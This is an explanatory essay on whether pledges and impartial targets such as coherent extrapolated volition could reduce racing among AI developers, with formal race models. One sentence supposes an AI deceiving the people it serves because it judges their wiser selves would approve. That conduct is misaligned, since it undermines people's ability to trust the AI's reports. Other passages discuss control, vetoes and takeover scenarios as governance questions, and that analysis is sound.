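# Commitments to benefit all of humanity as a way for AI developers to cooperate

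## Why developers might fight over what an advanced AI serves

No one has released a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, but several companies are trying to build one. Some of them, and some writers before them, hold that such a system should serve everyone alive, not only its owners. The obvious reason is fairness, but there is also a strategic one. A developer with little to fear from a rival's success has less reason to hurry and more time to test what it builds.

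The strategic reason dates back at least to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposed an AI that would do what people would agree they wanted if they knew more and thought longer. One of its stated aims was to give nobody a motive to fight over the AI's starting design. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* offered a "common good principle" that people should develop superintelligence only for everyone's benefit. OpenAI adopted a Charter in 2018 with the benefit of all humanity as its mission, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, restated that mission in *Our principles* in April 2026. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want the AI labs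 to agree on those limits, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

### What a target is

A target is whatever an AI's builders intend it to serve, such as one owner's wishes, a nation's interests, or everyone's interests. Getting the AI to pursue that target is a separate problem, called alignment, and current methods for it are unreliable. Yudkowsky compared choosing a target to explaining why you want to fly to London, and alignment to explaining a Boeing 747. He also complained that people prefer to argue about targets because it is easier and more fun. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, recommends his proposed target only to someone extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets. A dispute about targets is therefore about what happens if alignment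 works, since the choice of target makes no difference if it fails.

An impartial target for an AI gives the AI's builders no larger share or say than anyone else. Yudkowsky called the programmers of a future superintelligence "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no bigger vote than other people. Many quite different targets are impartial in this sense. For example, an AI could split new wealth equally among all living people, or it could take its instructions from a worldwide ballot.

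A benefit pledge asks for less. It is a developer's public promise that its advanced AI will benefit all of humanity, and a company could keep it to the letter by making everybody slightly better off and its shareholders immensely so. The promise also leaves open whether one system should work for all people or many systems should each work for one person. OpenAI now leans towards many. Its current goals, as Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, list them, include a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the milestone before superintelligence; OpenAI's Charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.)

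### Why the first developer might impose its own

Most inventions do not give the inventor control over what everyone else lives with. Companies that entered the car industry after the first carmaker still sold cars, and designed them as they liked.

Superintelligence might be different because AI can do AI research. Each generation of systems helps build the next, which is better at the research, so progress accelerates into what theorists call an intelligence explosion. A developer a few months ahead when this begins could finish it with a lead that nobody can close. Altman and Pachocki expect AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, and they think AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's own research by March 2028. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, collect the reasons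 why such a lead could turn into power over everyone else. Software can copy itself, so AI systems could soon outnumber people. Some of the analysts they cite worry that a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent by locating an enemy's missile submarines or building a missile defence that stops every missile. Whoever held such a system could stop others from finishing theirs, and then only what that one system served would matter.

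This is open to serious doubt. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other sceptics think that spies would soon wipe out any lead, or that slow procurement and production would delay even brilliant ideas. If the sceptics are right, several advanced AIs with different targets will exist side by side, and the choice of any single target will matter much less.

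But rivals can act on the chance of a decisive lead without being certain of one. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and in September 2026 the *New York Times* quoted President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who quote both, do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, but they worry that American talk of a race could start one.

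"Fighting" here mostly means racing, with developers cutting tests and safeguards to finish first. It could also mean military attack. States that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes started preventive wars, and Rendall and colleagues consider whether one state might attack another's data centres. They find such an attack hard to imagine between two nuclear powers while superintelligence remains a theory, and easier to imagine once an intelligence explosion is visibly under way.

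### What rivals can fight over

What an advanced AI serves is the most obvious thing for developers to fight over. If the winner's AI will serve the winner, everyone else has reason to fear the result, especially those whose values differ most from the winner's. In April 2026, after an alleged arson attack on his home, Altman described the pull of control as a "ring of power" dynamic, after the ring in Tolkien's novels that corrupts most of those who touch it. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes him as saying that the ring is "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not AGI itself. The only solution he saw was to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring", as Desmarais (2026) reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Rendall and colleagues, however, expect states and leaders to demand AI that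 serves their own interests.

Two developers could agree completely about the target, though, and still each want to reach it first, because the winner gains profit, power and standing. Two teams working on the same vaccine both want to stop the disease, but each also wants the patent. In AI the sums are very large. According to Desmarais, Anthropic's valuation reached $800 billion in April 2026, level with OpenAI's. Much of any such valuation is a bet on who will be ahead later. An impartial target doesn't reduce this incentive to race unless someone also arranges for the winnings to be shared.

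Rivals who agree on what an AI should serve, and have no interest in the rewards of winning, may still race because each thinks the other is careless about safety. When people asked Yudkowsky in 2004 what would happen if terrorists wrote a superintelligence, he replied that he would worry about them after he had finished worrying about brilliant, well-meaning university researchers with venture capital. The researchers were far more likely to build one first, and a botched AI would serve nobody, whoever had built it. OpenAI's Charter drew a similar distinction when it offered to help a competitor close to AGI only if that competitor was both "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". A project can easily be one without the other. Good intentions can even make this conflict worse, since a developer who cares a great deal about humanity and distrusts a competitor's testing has more reason to try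 to finish first.

### How an impartial target is supposed to help

The argument begins with what the summary of Bostrom's chapter calls a race dynamic. Several projects are close to success, and the first to succeed will benefit substantially, so each gives up some safety for a better chance of winning. None would give up all of it, because a developer gains nothing from winning if its AI destroys the world. Developers that mind losing more will give up more safety.

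An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a developer values its own safe success at 100 and a disaster at 0. If it works carefully, it has an even chance of beating an equally careful rival. If it skimps on testing, its chance of finishing first rises to 70%, but one in five of those wins ends in disaster. If it detests the rival's target and values the rival's success at only 10, working carefully is worth 55 on average and skimping is worth 59, so it skimps. Suppose instead that both aim at the same impartial target and the developer values the rival's success at 90. With the same odds, working carefully is worth 95 and skimping is worth 83, so it works carefully.

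If every developer had the same impartial goal, each would mind less about losing to another, so each would race less and take more care.

With the same numbers, distrust over safety can undo the benefit of a shared target. A developer that fully shares its rival's target, but thinks the rival has a 70% chance of failing to make its AI safe, should value the rival's finishing first at 27 rather than 90. At that value, skimping on safety is again the slightly better choice.

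The argument also depends on the assumption that less racing means more safety, which is open to dispute. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose a race but also present the case for speed, which is that the benefits of aligned AGI would arrive sooner and that alignment research may depend on having the newest systems, both to study and to use as researchers. Miles Brundage, whose comments on Bostrom appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubted that safety and performance always trade off. Customers may reward careful companies, and an AI designed to work closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. Where that is so, competition does less harm, so there is less to gain from removing the motive for it.

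Developers will mind losing less only if several conditions hold, one of which is that everyone in a position to compete finds the target acceptable. A group that finds the promised outcome intolerable still has a reason to fight, however evenly that outcome treats people. Yudkowsky set aside the projects that wanted to take over the world and those too reckless to doubt themselves, and asked whether the remaining cautious projects would have anything to fight over. He wrote that he didn't know. He guessed that they wouldn't know either, and could agree not to care as long as they remained unsure.

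Developers must also share the gains, or they will still have something to fight over. While building an AI that treats all people alike, a company could still gain revenue and influence that its competitors wanted.

Rivals must also settle on the same impartial rule. Two laboratories can both be sincerely impartial, but if one favours equal wealth and the other favours a world ballot, each may think the other is about to make a permanent mistake. If they cannot negotiate, they need a focal point, an option that people expect each other to choose because it stands out. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station and cannot phone will probably both walk to the big clock.

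They must also believe each other. A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it would hurt whoever made it, would be visible, or is impossible. A tenant's promise to leave the flat clean becomes credible when they hand over a deposit. AI developers are mostly like a tenant without a deposit, because competitors cannot see what a company is training its systems to serve, and the company can change its published principles. In his 2026 principles, Altman says that OpenAI expects to update its positions and undertakes to be open about when, how and why.

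A developer does not have to fully believe a rival's promise for it to matter. In the invented example, a developer that gives the promise even odds of being kept would value the rival's success at 50, halfway between 10 and 90, and care would still beat skimping by 75 to 71. Real developers' values may be very different, and the pressure to race still seems strong. OpenAI's pledge was eight years old when Altman and Pachocki wrote, in June 2026, that the incentives around commercial and national competition "are hard to escape". A month later, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Either too few developers have made such a promise, or their rivals do not find it acceptable, generous, specific or believable enough to change what they do.

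## The extrapolated-volition argument: a target no group needs to fear

An impartial target can ease a race between AI developers only if the likely losers could accept the result. Coherent extrapolated volition is an early and unusually detailed attempt at such a target. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a superintelligence would work out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, and act where those wishes agreed, rather than follow a list of values that everyone shares.

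### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky began with the example of Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. His decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to take box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was. A helper who knows this and silently hands Fred box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him.

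Extrapolating a volition means working out such answers for harder questions. The AI would start by modeling the minds of the people now alive. (Who else should count, and how much, is a separate dispute.) It would then estimate how these people's wishes would change under several improvements. They would know more, as Fred would if someone opened the boxes. They would also think faster, so they would notice better ways to get what they want.

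They would also be more like the people they wish they were. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the murder, it is not part of Fred's volition. Finally, people would have "grown up farther together". The AI would model them arguing with and influencing each other, because nobody's values develop in isolation.

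Such a guess deserves less trust the further it goes from the actual person, a gap Yudkowsky called distance. At a short distance, Fred would agree as soon as someone explained the result to him. At a medium distance, he would need a long education first, and at a long distance, he could not understand the result. The guess may also be unreliable because Fred's future wishes are unpredictable, which Yudkowsky called spread, or because they contradict each other, which he called muddle. He thought that people should make only short-distance guesses about each other, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought different precautions applied to an AI that could model minds in detail.

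### Acting only where people agree

The AI would then compare different people's extrapolated wishes and look for coherence. Yudkowsky defined this as strong agreement between many people whose wishes are clear and predictable, without strong disagreement from others. Because the strength and clarity of wishes count as well as the number of people who share them, a weak, confused preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%.

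He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He wrote that this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that already exist.

Where people would not agree, the AI would leave the matter alone. In Arbital's example, the AI should stop a rogue machine from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want it to, but should stay out of choosing the best pizza toppings, on which people might never agree. A LessWrong reference page quotes Yudkowsky explaining that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of people's wishes that fit together and keep the other possibilities open. He did not mean it as a prediction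 that their wishes would fit together. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

Yudkowsky expected some agreement because many quarrels depend on factual mistakes, hasty thinking, or impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side in a feud hates the other, while goodwill like Gandhi's extends to everyone and adds up. These guesses are plausible, but nobody can test them without something like the AI he was describing.

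The restraint matters for cooperation because it protects groups that expect to be outnumbered. A small religious community does not need to control the AI if a majority that only mildly favors banning its worship cannot use the AI to do so.

Yudkowsky weakened that protection almost immediately. Within two days of writing the essay, he called it obsolete because he had confused two purposes. One was to design the "initial dynamic", the process the AI starts with, which is meant to find out what people want and which they could replace with a constitution, a different AI or nothing at all. The other was to describe a "Nice Place to Live", the world that might result. He now thought the cautious rules about agreement belonged mostly to the second purpose. If every change needed near-consensus, people could be stuck with the programmers' first attempt, so a large enough majority might need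 the power to rewrite the process outright. He kept the basic proposal but warned that he might scrap it in 2005.

So a minority does have something to fear. Yudkowsky called it "a real possibility" that 80% of people, fully extrapolated, would turn out to be selfish and vote to exclude the other 20% from the process. When a correspondent worried that nothing in the proposal ruled this out, Yudkowsky answered that he would not write in a bill of rights. He said that choosing rights for everyone would itself be a way of taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten, he expected to get at least three wrong. He guessed that people would add a bill of rights themselves.

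The same correspondent, a self-described libertarian, disliked the idea of any majority coercing individuals. Yudkowsky replied that a collective process could decide to hand all power to individuals, but a process built on individuals could never decide to become collective, so anyone unsure which is right should start with the collective one. That is a good argument for people who are unsure, but someone certain that a majority has no authority to coerce individuals would still have a reason to stop the project.

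The later Arbital entry proposes protecting minorities through bargaining. It uses Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament, in which the delegates for each outlook have limited influence and can use it on the issues that matter most to them. A few people who care intensely about animals could protect them, provided most others don't care much either way. But any bargain depends on what happens if the talks fail, and in Bostrom's original version a lottery would then make one delegate dictator.

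Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in using this lottery as a starting point. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be 100 times as bad as heaven would be good. If heaven is worth 1 to the other 99% and having nothing is worth 0, the lottery is worth 0.99 minus 1, or −0.01, to them. They would rather have nothing than take the lottery, so the 1% could demand everything. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the lottery as a starting point. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement the proposal.

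*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* suggests fixing the problem by counting a preference about Steve only if it shows concern for his well-being or if he would approve of counting it. The same post warns that successfully building an AI with a bad target could cause suffering on a vast scale. A group does not have to be selfish or paranoid to worry about a rival's version of extrapolated volition, because the details could determine whether that group's future is very good or terrible.

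### Advice with the name deleted

Yudkowsky listed seven aims for his proposal, two of which concern cooperation. One was to avoid hijacking humanity's destiny, and the other was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the initial dynamic. Bostrom later restated the reasons behind both.

Yudkowsky did not claim that programmers could be neutral. Handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision, and different starting definitions of what people want might lead to permanently different worlds. But the programmers would be choosing between mathematical definitions and training methods, and the code would contain nothing about political parties or who should rule Australia. One of the random numbers that start the program might make you ruler of Australia, but nobody could tell which. People have little reason to fight over a choice if they cannot tell which option favours them.

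That reason weakens as prediction improves. A developer with a very capable AI could ask it which definition of "want" would suit the company or the country, and then argue for that definition on principle.

Critics often asked Yudkowsky about a hypothetical man called Dennis, who believes he should own the world and therefore objects to extrapolated volition as unfair. Yudkowsky responded by asking whether the critic, as a third party, would advise the programmers to listen to Dennis. The critic cannot tell them to hand the world to the critic instead, because Yudkowsky would delete the adviser's own name from any advice before reading it. So even a completely selfish adviser does best to recommend ignoring claims like Dennis's. Yudkowsky said he had never heard anyone make Dennis's objection on their own behalf.

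A small office could use the same test. Suppose a manager asks the staff who should get the only room with a window, and crosses out their names in the answers. This rules out "give it to me" but not "draw lots" or "give it to whoever has worked here longest", which the longest-serving employee might well suggest. Deleting names removes only the crudest kind of favouritism. Without mentioning itself, an AI company could propose that whoever builds the first superintelligence should decide what it serves, and a government could propose that the AI follow the values of the world's oldest democracy.

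Another of Yudkowsky's thought experiments, which grew out of the question about terrorists writing a superintelligence, addresses this weakness. He expected ordinary al-Qaeda programmers to fail at alignment and cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He then imagined extraordinary ones who could solve the technical problems, knew they might be mistaken, and feared ruining the future of Islam, but who still held all of al-Qaeda's moral beliefs.

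One of these programmers suggests imagining an atheistic American Jew who is writing a superintelligence, and asking what advice would stop even him from ruining the future of Islam. The programmer says they should follow that advice themselves, because they are sinners too. Another proposes telling the American to study the Qur'an and implement it. That advice contains nobody's name, so it would pass the earlier test, but a colleague points out that the American would never take it. They need advice general enough to rescue someone from errors he cannot see in himself. The argument most likely to persuade the American to follow it is that he would want the programmers to follow it too.

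Yudkowsky put himself in the American's place. He thought the terrorists would tell him not to trust his present self, and to extrapolate a version of himself who knew more and had grown up farther together with humanity. Since they could not persuade him to include only Muslims, they would tell him to include the whole world. They might worry that only a quarter of the world is Muslim, and so ask him to extrapolate to a medium distance, which they would believe was far enough for everyone to see the truth of Islam. He and they would not try to settle what should happen at long distances, and would let the medium-distance volitions decide. Yudkowsky tried to follow the same advice he would give the terrorists.

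In Yudkowsky's story, nobody changes their mind about God, and the terrorists accept the procedure because they expect it to prove them right. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), which rejects extrapolated volition as a way of thinking about AI, wrongly describes the fundamentalists and the atheist as accepting each other's arguments and discovering that they share a single extrapolated volition.

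He wrote "I honestly don't know" about whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over once the power-hungry and the reckless were set aside. He knew of at most one project with the necessary moral caution, so he could only guess that two such projects would be equally unsure and could agree not to care.

This conclusion is modest, and it depends largely on whom Yudkowsky excludes. Before asking his question, he removes everyone who wants to rule and everyone who would not mind starting a fight, including the developers who most worry their rivals. A government that wants AI to serve its national interest is in Dennis's position, even if it has never thought of itself as wanting to own the world, and its rivals cannot make it take the deleted-name test.

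### Agreeing on a method before anyone knows the answer

The Arbital entry gives a different reason why rivals might cooperate, one that does not require special humility. People who disagree about an answer can still agree on how to find it. In the entry's example, a scientist called Millikan believes the electron's mass is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and another, called Nannikan, believes it is a million times smaller. Each would object if the other programmed their own figure into an AI, and both would reject a compromise halfway between the exponents because they consider it wrong. But both might agree to give the AI the rules of probability and a preference for simple explanations, and let it work out the mass from the evidence.

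Similarly, two groups with opposed moralities might agree that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more. Arbital notes that such agreement is easier before the AI has produced an answer, or if it never reveals the answer. At that stage, it is hard for anyone to recruit allies for an AI that follows only their own extrapolated wishes. If Alice wants the AI to follow her wishes and not Bob's, she has to convince Carol that hers are closer to Carol's than Bob's are, and Carol may reasonably ask why the AI shouldn't extrapolate her wishes too.

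An example with invented numbers shows how much the timing matters. Suppose two groups each value a world run on their own principles at 100 and a world run on the other's at 10, and each is 80% sure that better-informed people would side with it. Each then values the shared method at 82, whichever group builds the AI, so neither has a reason to rush to build it first. Once they learn which side better-informed people would take, the method is worth 100 to one group and 10 to the other. The losing group then has as much reason to fight as if its rival had imposed its views.

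The groups cannot both be right about which principles the method would favor, so their willingness to accept it depends partly on overconfidence. But even if each gave itself only even odds, it would value the method at 55, so agreeing on it would still be much less frightening than a rival's victory, worth 10. Groups that expect to lose would gain nothing from the method. Examples are a sect that considers the rest of humanity beyond persuasion and a billionaire who mainly wants to stay richer than everyone else. Both groups in the example also have some temptation to cheat, because they would still rather impose their own principles, worth 100, than run the method, worth 82.

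On his mailing list, Yudkowsky let people argue about what the AI would decide only if they had donated to his institute. A $10 donation allowed 48 hours of arguing, and $1,000 allowed it until the Singularity. He thought these arguments distracted from technical work, but each faction could also use them to judge whether it was likely to lose.

A deeper difficulty is that moral questions may not have answers that exist independently of us, in the way that an electron has a mass whether or not anyone measures it. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects that Yudkowsky's proposal treats disagreement as a mistake that clearer thinking would remove, and so assumes that there is a coherent set of values to discover. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise does not assume that human flourishing has one coherent endpoint,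 and aims instead to help people and organisations pursue many different goals.

Yudkowsky drew a similar contrast in *AGI Ruin*, which he wrote in 2022 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. He observed that failed predictions correct a mind's false beliefs, whereas many different sets of goals are stable and nothing comparable corrects them. He was explaining why training could leave an AI with the wrong goals, but the point also weakens the comparison with the electron. Experiments would push Millikan and Nannikan towards the same number, but more knowledge might not bring two moralities together.

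The proposal's answer is that the AI acts only where wishes converge. If very few do, it does very little, which would be safe but would leave the rivals' original quarrel unresolved. Each rival might then consider building a second AI that would take sides.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that nobody can tell what extrapolated volition requires without solving the whole problem of extrapolation. It suggests agreeing on less, namely a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, because almost any goal needs these to succeed. Developers could check some of this today against outside facts. The standard would also bind the AI in cases where extrapolated volition would not. For example, if an AI concluded that wiser versions of the people it serves would approve of a kindly deception, the standard would still forbid the deception,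 even though Yudkowsky's target would call for it. Rivals might find such a standard easier to accept, but it does not decide what the AI is for, which is the question they were likely to fight over.

### Checking the answer

Developers who built such an AI would want to check its conclusions before letting it act on them, because the extrapolation might contain a mistake, and a superintelligence acting on it could be fatal. But looking would also tempt them to interfere. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build the AI, look at the future it has planned, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. They would be imposing their own values if they overrode it, but refusing to look could leave them unaware of a programming error that destroys their world.

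A shocking result would not show that something had gone wrong. Yudkowsky pointed out that Americans of 1800 would have been appalled by the America of 2000, and that many who opposed slavery would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He was certain that any good future would contain something that would horrify people today.

His compromise was to let the programmers veto the outcome but not edit it. They could halt the AI, or appoint what he called a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. Arbital adds a way to enforce this limit, in which the judge sits in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that no other information gets out.

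But a developer who can use the off switch to reject an outcome, change the method slightly and try again is in effect choosing between outcomes. Yudkowsky would have allowed about three attempts, which he calculated as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-two logarithm of three). Sixteen attempts would give four bits, and he thought programmers should be extremely reluctant to go that far. Arbital also warns that after many attempts, the version that finally passes inspection may just be the first one whose flaws nobody can see.

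Arbital also sketches a more elaborate check in case most of humanity turns out to be selfish. The AI would first extrapolate everyone's wishes. It would then extrapolate only the project's contributors, weighted by how much they had contributed, and let these extrapolated contributors accept or reject the result. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given unchecked power. A second rejection would shut the AI down.

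This might well prevent a disaster, but it departs from strict impartiality by giving the builders and their funders a veto that nobody else has. A rival laboratory that had contributed nothing to the winning project would have to trust the winner's backers to veto only horrific outcomes, not ones that merely disappointed them. Extending the veto to rivals would reassure them, but it would also give more people the power to switch the AI off.

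### Why the first superintelligence would probably serve something else

The argument assumes that someone can build an AI that extrapolates humanity's volition. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that an attempt by ordinary programming would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". The AI would have to learn what it means for a person to know more or to become wiser, and these ideas involve many value judgements.

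He later concluded that nobody should attempt extrapolated volition as a first project. Arbital recommends starting with something narrower, which would carry out a limited task and reduce the immediate danger. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that extrapolated volition was far out of reach for a first try because it was too strange and complicated to teach. He thought that trying to build a corrigible AI, one that lets its operators correct it or shut it down, was less hopeless but would probably still kill everyone.

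Yudkowsky's recent statements are no more optimistic. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, argues that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds one with anything like current methods. In August 2026 he debated Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution, at a conference. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond the reach of current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. If Irving is right, an ambitious target may become practical sooner than Yudkowsky thinks. The 2025 article's main claims and the debate exchange concern alignment, not whether extrapolated volition is the right ideal.

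If developers follow the advice to start with something narrower, their rivals have to worry about who controls the AI. Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argues that the only safe design is an AI that defers entirely to its human operators and has no views of its own about how the world should be, according to Robert Wilbin's introduction to an interview with him. Such an AI might be safer to build, but it would do what its operators told it to. A competitor could therefore fear an obedient superintelligence in another company's hands as much as one with that company's values built in.

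Arbital's solution is for the people involved to agree in advance that extrapolated volition will be the target of their second AI, and to set up checks now so that whoever is in charge later still works towards it. But by the time the winner had to keep that promise, its first AI might have made it too powerful for anyone to enforce the agreement.

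## What less hostility does to a race: the formal models

The earlier example, in which a developer either worked carefully or skimped on testing, treated the rival's behaviour as fixed, but real rivals react to each other. If one cuts its testing, the others have more reason to cut theirs, so a little hostility could produce a very dangerous race. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers have built mathematical models to work out how far such reactions go. In most of these models, less hostility makes a race safer. How much safer depends on how many developers are racing, what they know about each other, and why they want to win.

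### Teams, scores and enmity

Much of this work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' AIs do no harm.

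The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with haste. If µ is 0.5, the least capable team can match the most capable by giving up half of its precautions. If µ is 5, a team can't close a large gap in skill even by giving up all of them.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the earlier example, the developer that valued its own success at 100 and its rival's at 10 had an enmity of 0.9. Sharing a target reduced that to 0.1.

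The model assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and that any team can make itself completely safe by going slowly enough. A real AI developer, though, might win the race and cause a disaster even after taking every precaution it knew about. A risk of zero in the model therefore means only that racing adds no danger of its own.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

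All the teams then face the same decision, so we can look for a level of safety, s, that no team would want to change if all the others chose it (a Nash equilibrium). If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its score rises by ε and its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. This is easiest to see with two teams, where ε/µ is roughly the chance that the rival was ahead by less than ε. The figure is the same for any number of teams because two effects cancel out: a larger field has more rivals who might be just ahead, but it is less likely that nobody else is further ahead still.

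Winning is worth s to the team, because its AI works with probability s. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The difference is es, so the cut in safety gains the team εes/µ. It also has a cost. The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by ε, which costs it ε/n. The team has no reason to move in either direction when the gain and the cost are equal:

es/µ = 1/n, and so s = µ/(en).

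If µ is at least as large as en, the formula gives 1 or more, and every team takes full care. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

With µ at 0.5, two teams that hate each other (e = 1) choose a safety level of 0.25 and face a 75% risk of disaster. Halving their enmity to 0.5 reduces the risk to 50%, and halving it again to 0.25 removes it. At that point the teams still care who wins, but not enough to accept the extra danger for a slightly better chance of winning.

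Enmity must be much lower to eliminate the risk with five teams than with two. At an enmity of 0.25, two teams are perfectly careful, but five still face a 60% risk, which disappears only when enmity is 0.1 or below.

Enmity and the number of teams enter the formula only as a product, so halving one while doubling the other leaves the risk unchanged. Two teams with an enmity of 1, four with 0.5 and eight with 0.25 all face the same 75% risk. If a shared target made developers half as hostile but doubled their number, it would not make this race any safer. The 2013 paper recommends reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, and reducing the number of teams by encouraging groups to merge.

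In a newer model that doesn't rely on hostility, having more competitors also makes the race more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

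### When each team knows its own strength

A laboratory usually has a better idea of its own capability than of its competitors'. In the version of the model that allows for this, a team's safety, s(x), depends on its own capability, x. More capable teams still get higher scores, so a team wins if all n − 1 rivals are less capable, which has probability (x/µ)^(n−1).

If the team lowers its safety by ε, it overtakes rivals who are slightly more capable. How many it overtakes depends on how closely the scores are packed. When capability rises by one unit, safety rises by s′, so the score rises by only 1 − s′. If s′ is close to 1, teams of very different capability have almost the same score, and a tiny cut in safety jumps past many of them. Balancing the gain against the cost, as before, gives

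e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′).

Trying a solution of the form s(x) = kx turns this into e(n − 1)k = 1 − k, so

s(x) = x/(1 + e(n − 1)),

up to a maximum of 1. The equation has other solutions, but they all run off to infinity for the weakest teams, which is impossible because safety has to stay between 0 and 1. The winner is the most capable team, whose capability averages nµ/(n + 1). As long as µ is less than 1 + e(n − 1), the risk of disaster is therefore

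1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(1 + e(n − 1))].

As enmity approaches 0, the last bracket approaches 1 and the risk approaches 1 − nµ/(n + 1), which is well above zero whenever µ is below 1. For two teams with µ at 0.5, the risk falls only from 83% at full enmity to 67% when the teams hardly care who wins.

This result is strange, since two teams that hardly mind who wins should have little reason to hurry. It starts with the weakest teams. A team that will almost certainly lose gives up very little by being reckless, because its recklessness matters only if it wins, so even slight enmity is enough to make it reckless. Slightly stronger teams then cut their own safety to avoid losing to a reckless one, and the teams above them do the same. When enmity is close to zero, a team with a capability of 0.3 chooses a safety level of about 0.3, mainly to stop a more careless team from winning. If it took full care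 instead, it would always lose, sometimes to a rival with a capability and a safety level of 0.1.

If enmity is exactly zero, everyone taking full care is an equilibrium, because each team already has the best result it can get. Risk is then 67 percentage points lower than when teams care only very slightly who wins, a difference that is hard to take literally.

The jump depends on the assumption that the best score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption for races between two states. They added luck, controlled by a number m that they called decisiveness. When m is 10, a lead of 0.1 in the score multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 2.7. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes the 2013 formula.

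When luck helps decide who wins, low enmity again makes the race safer. Suppose your rival takes full care and you are considering a small cut in safety, ε. If your chance of winning is P, the cut raises it by mP(1 − P)ε, and each unit of extra chance is worth e to you, where e is the level of enmity. The cut also lowers your expected payoff by Pε because it reduces safety. You can gain from it only if em(1 − P) is greater than 1, which is impossible once enmity is 1/m or less. If m is 10, both sides can take full care at any enmity up to 0.1 because neither gains by cutting safety. A weak team now has a chance of winning by luck, so it has something to lose by being reckless, and the teams don't start cutting safety out of fear of each other.

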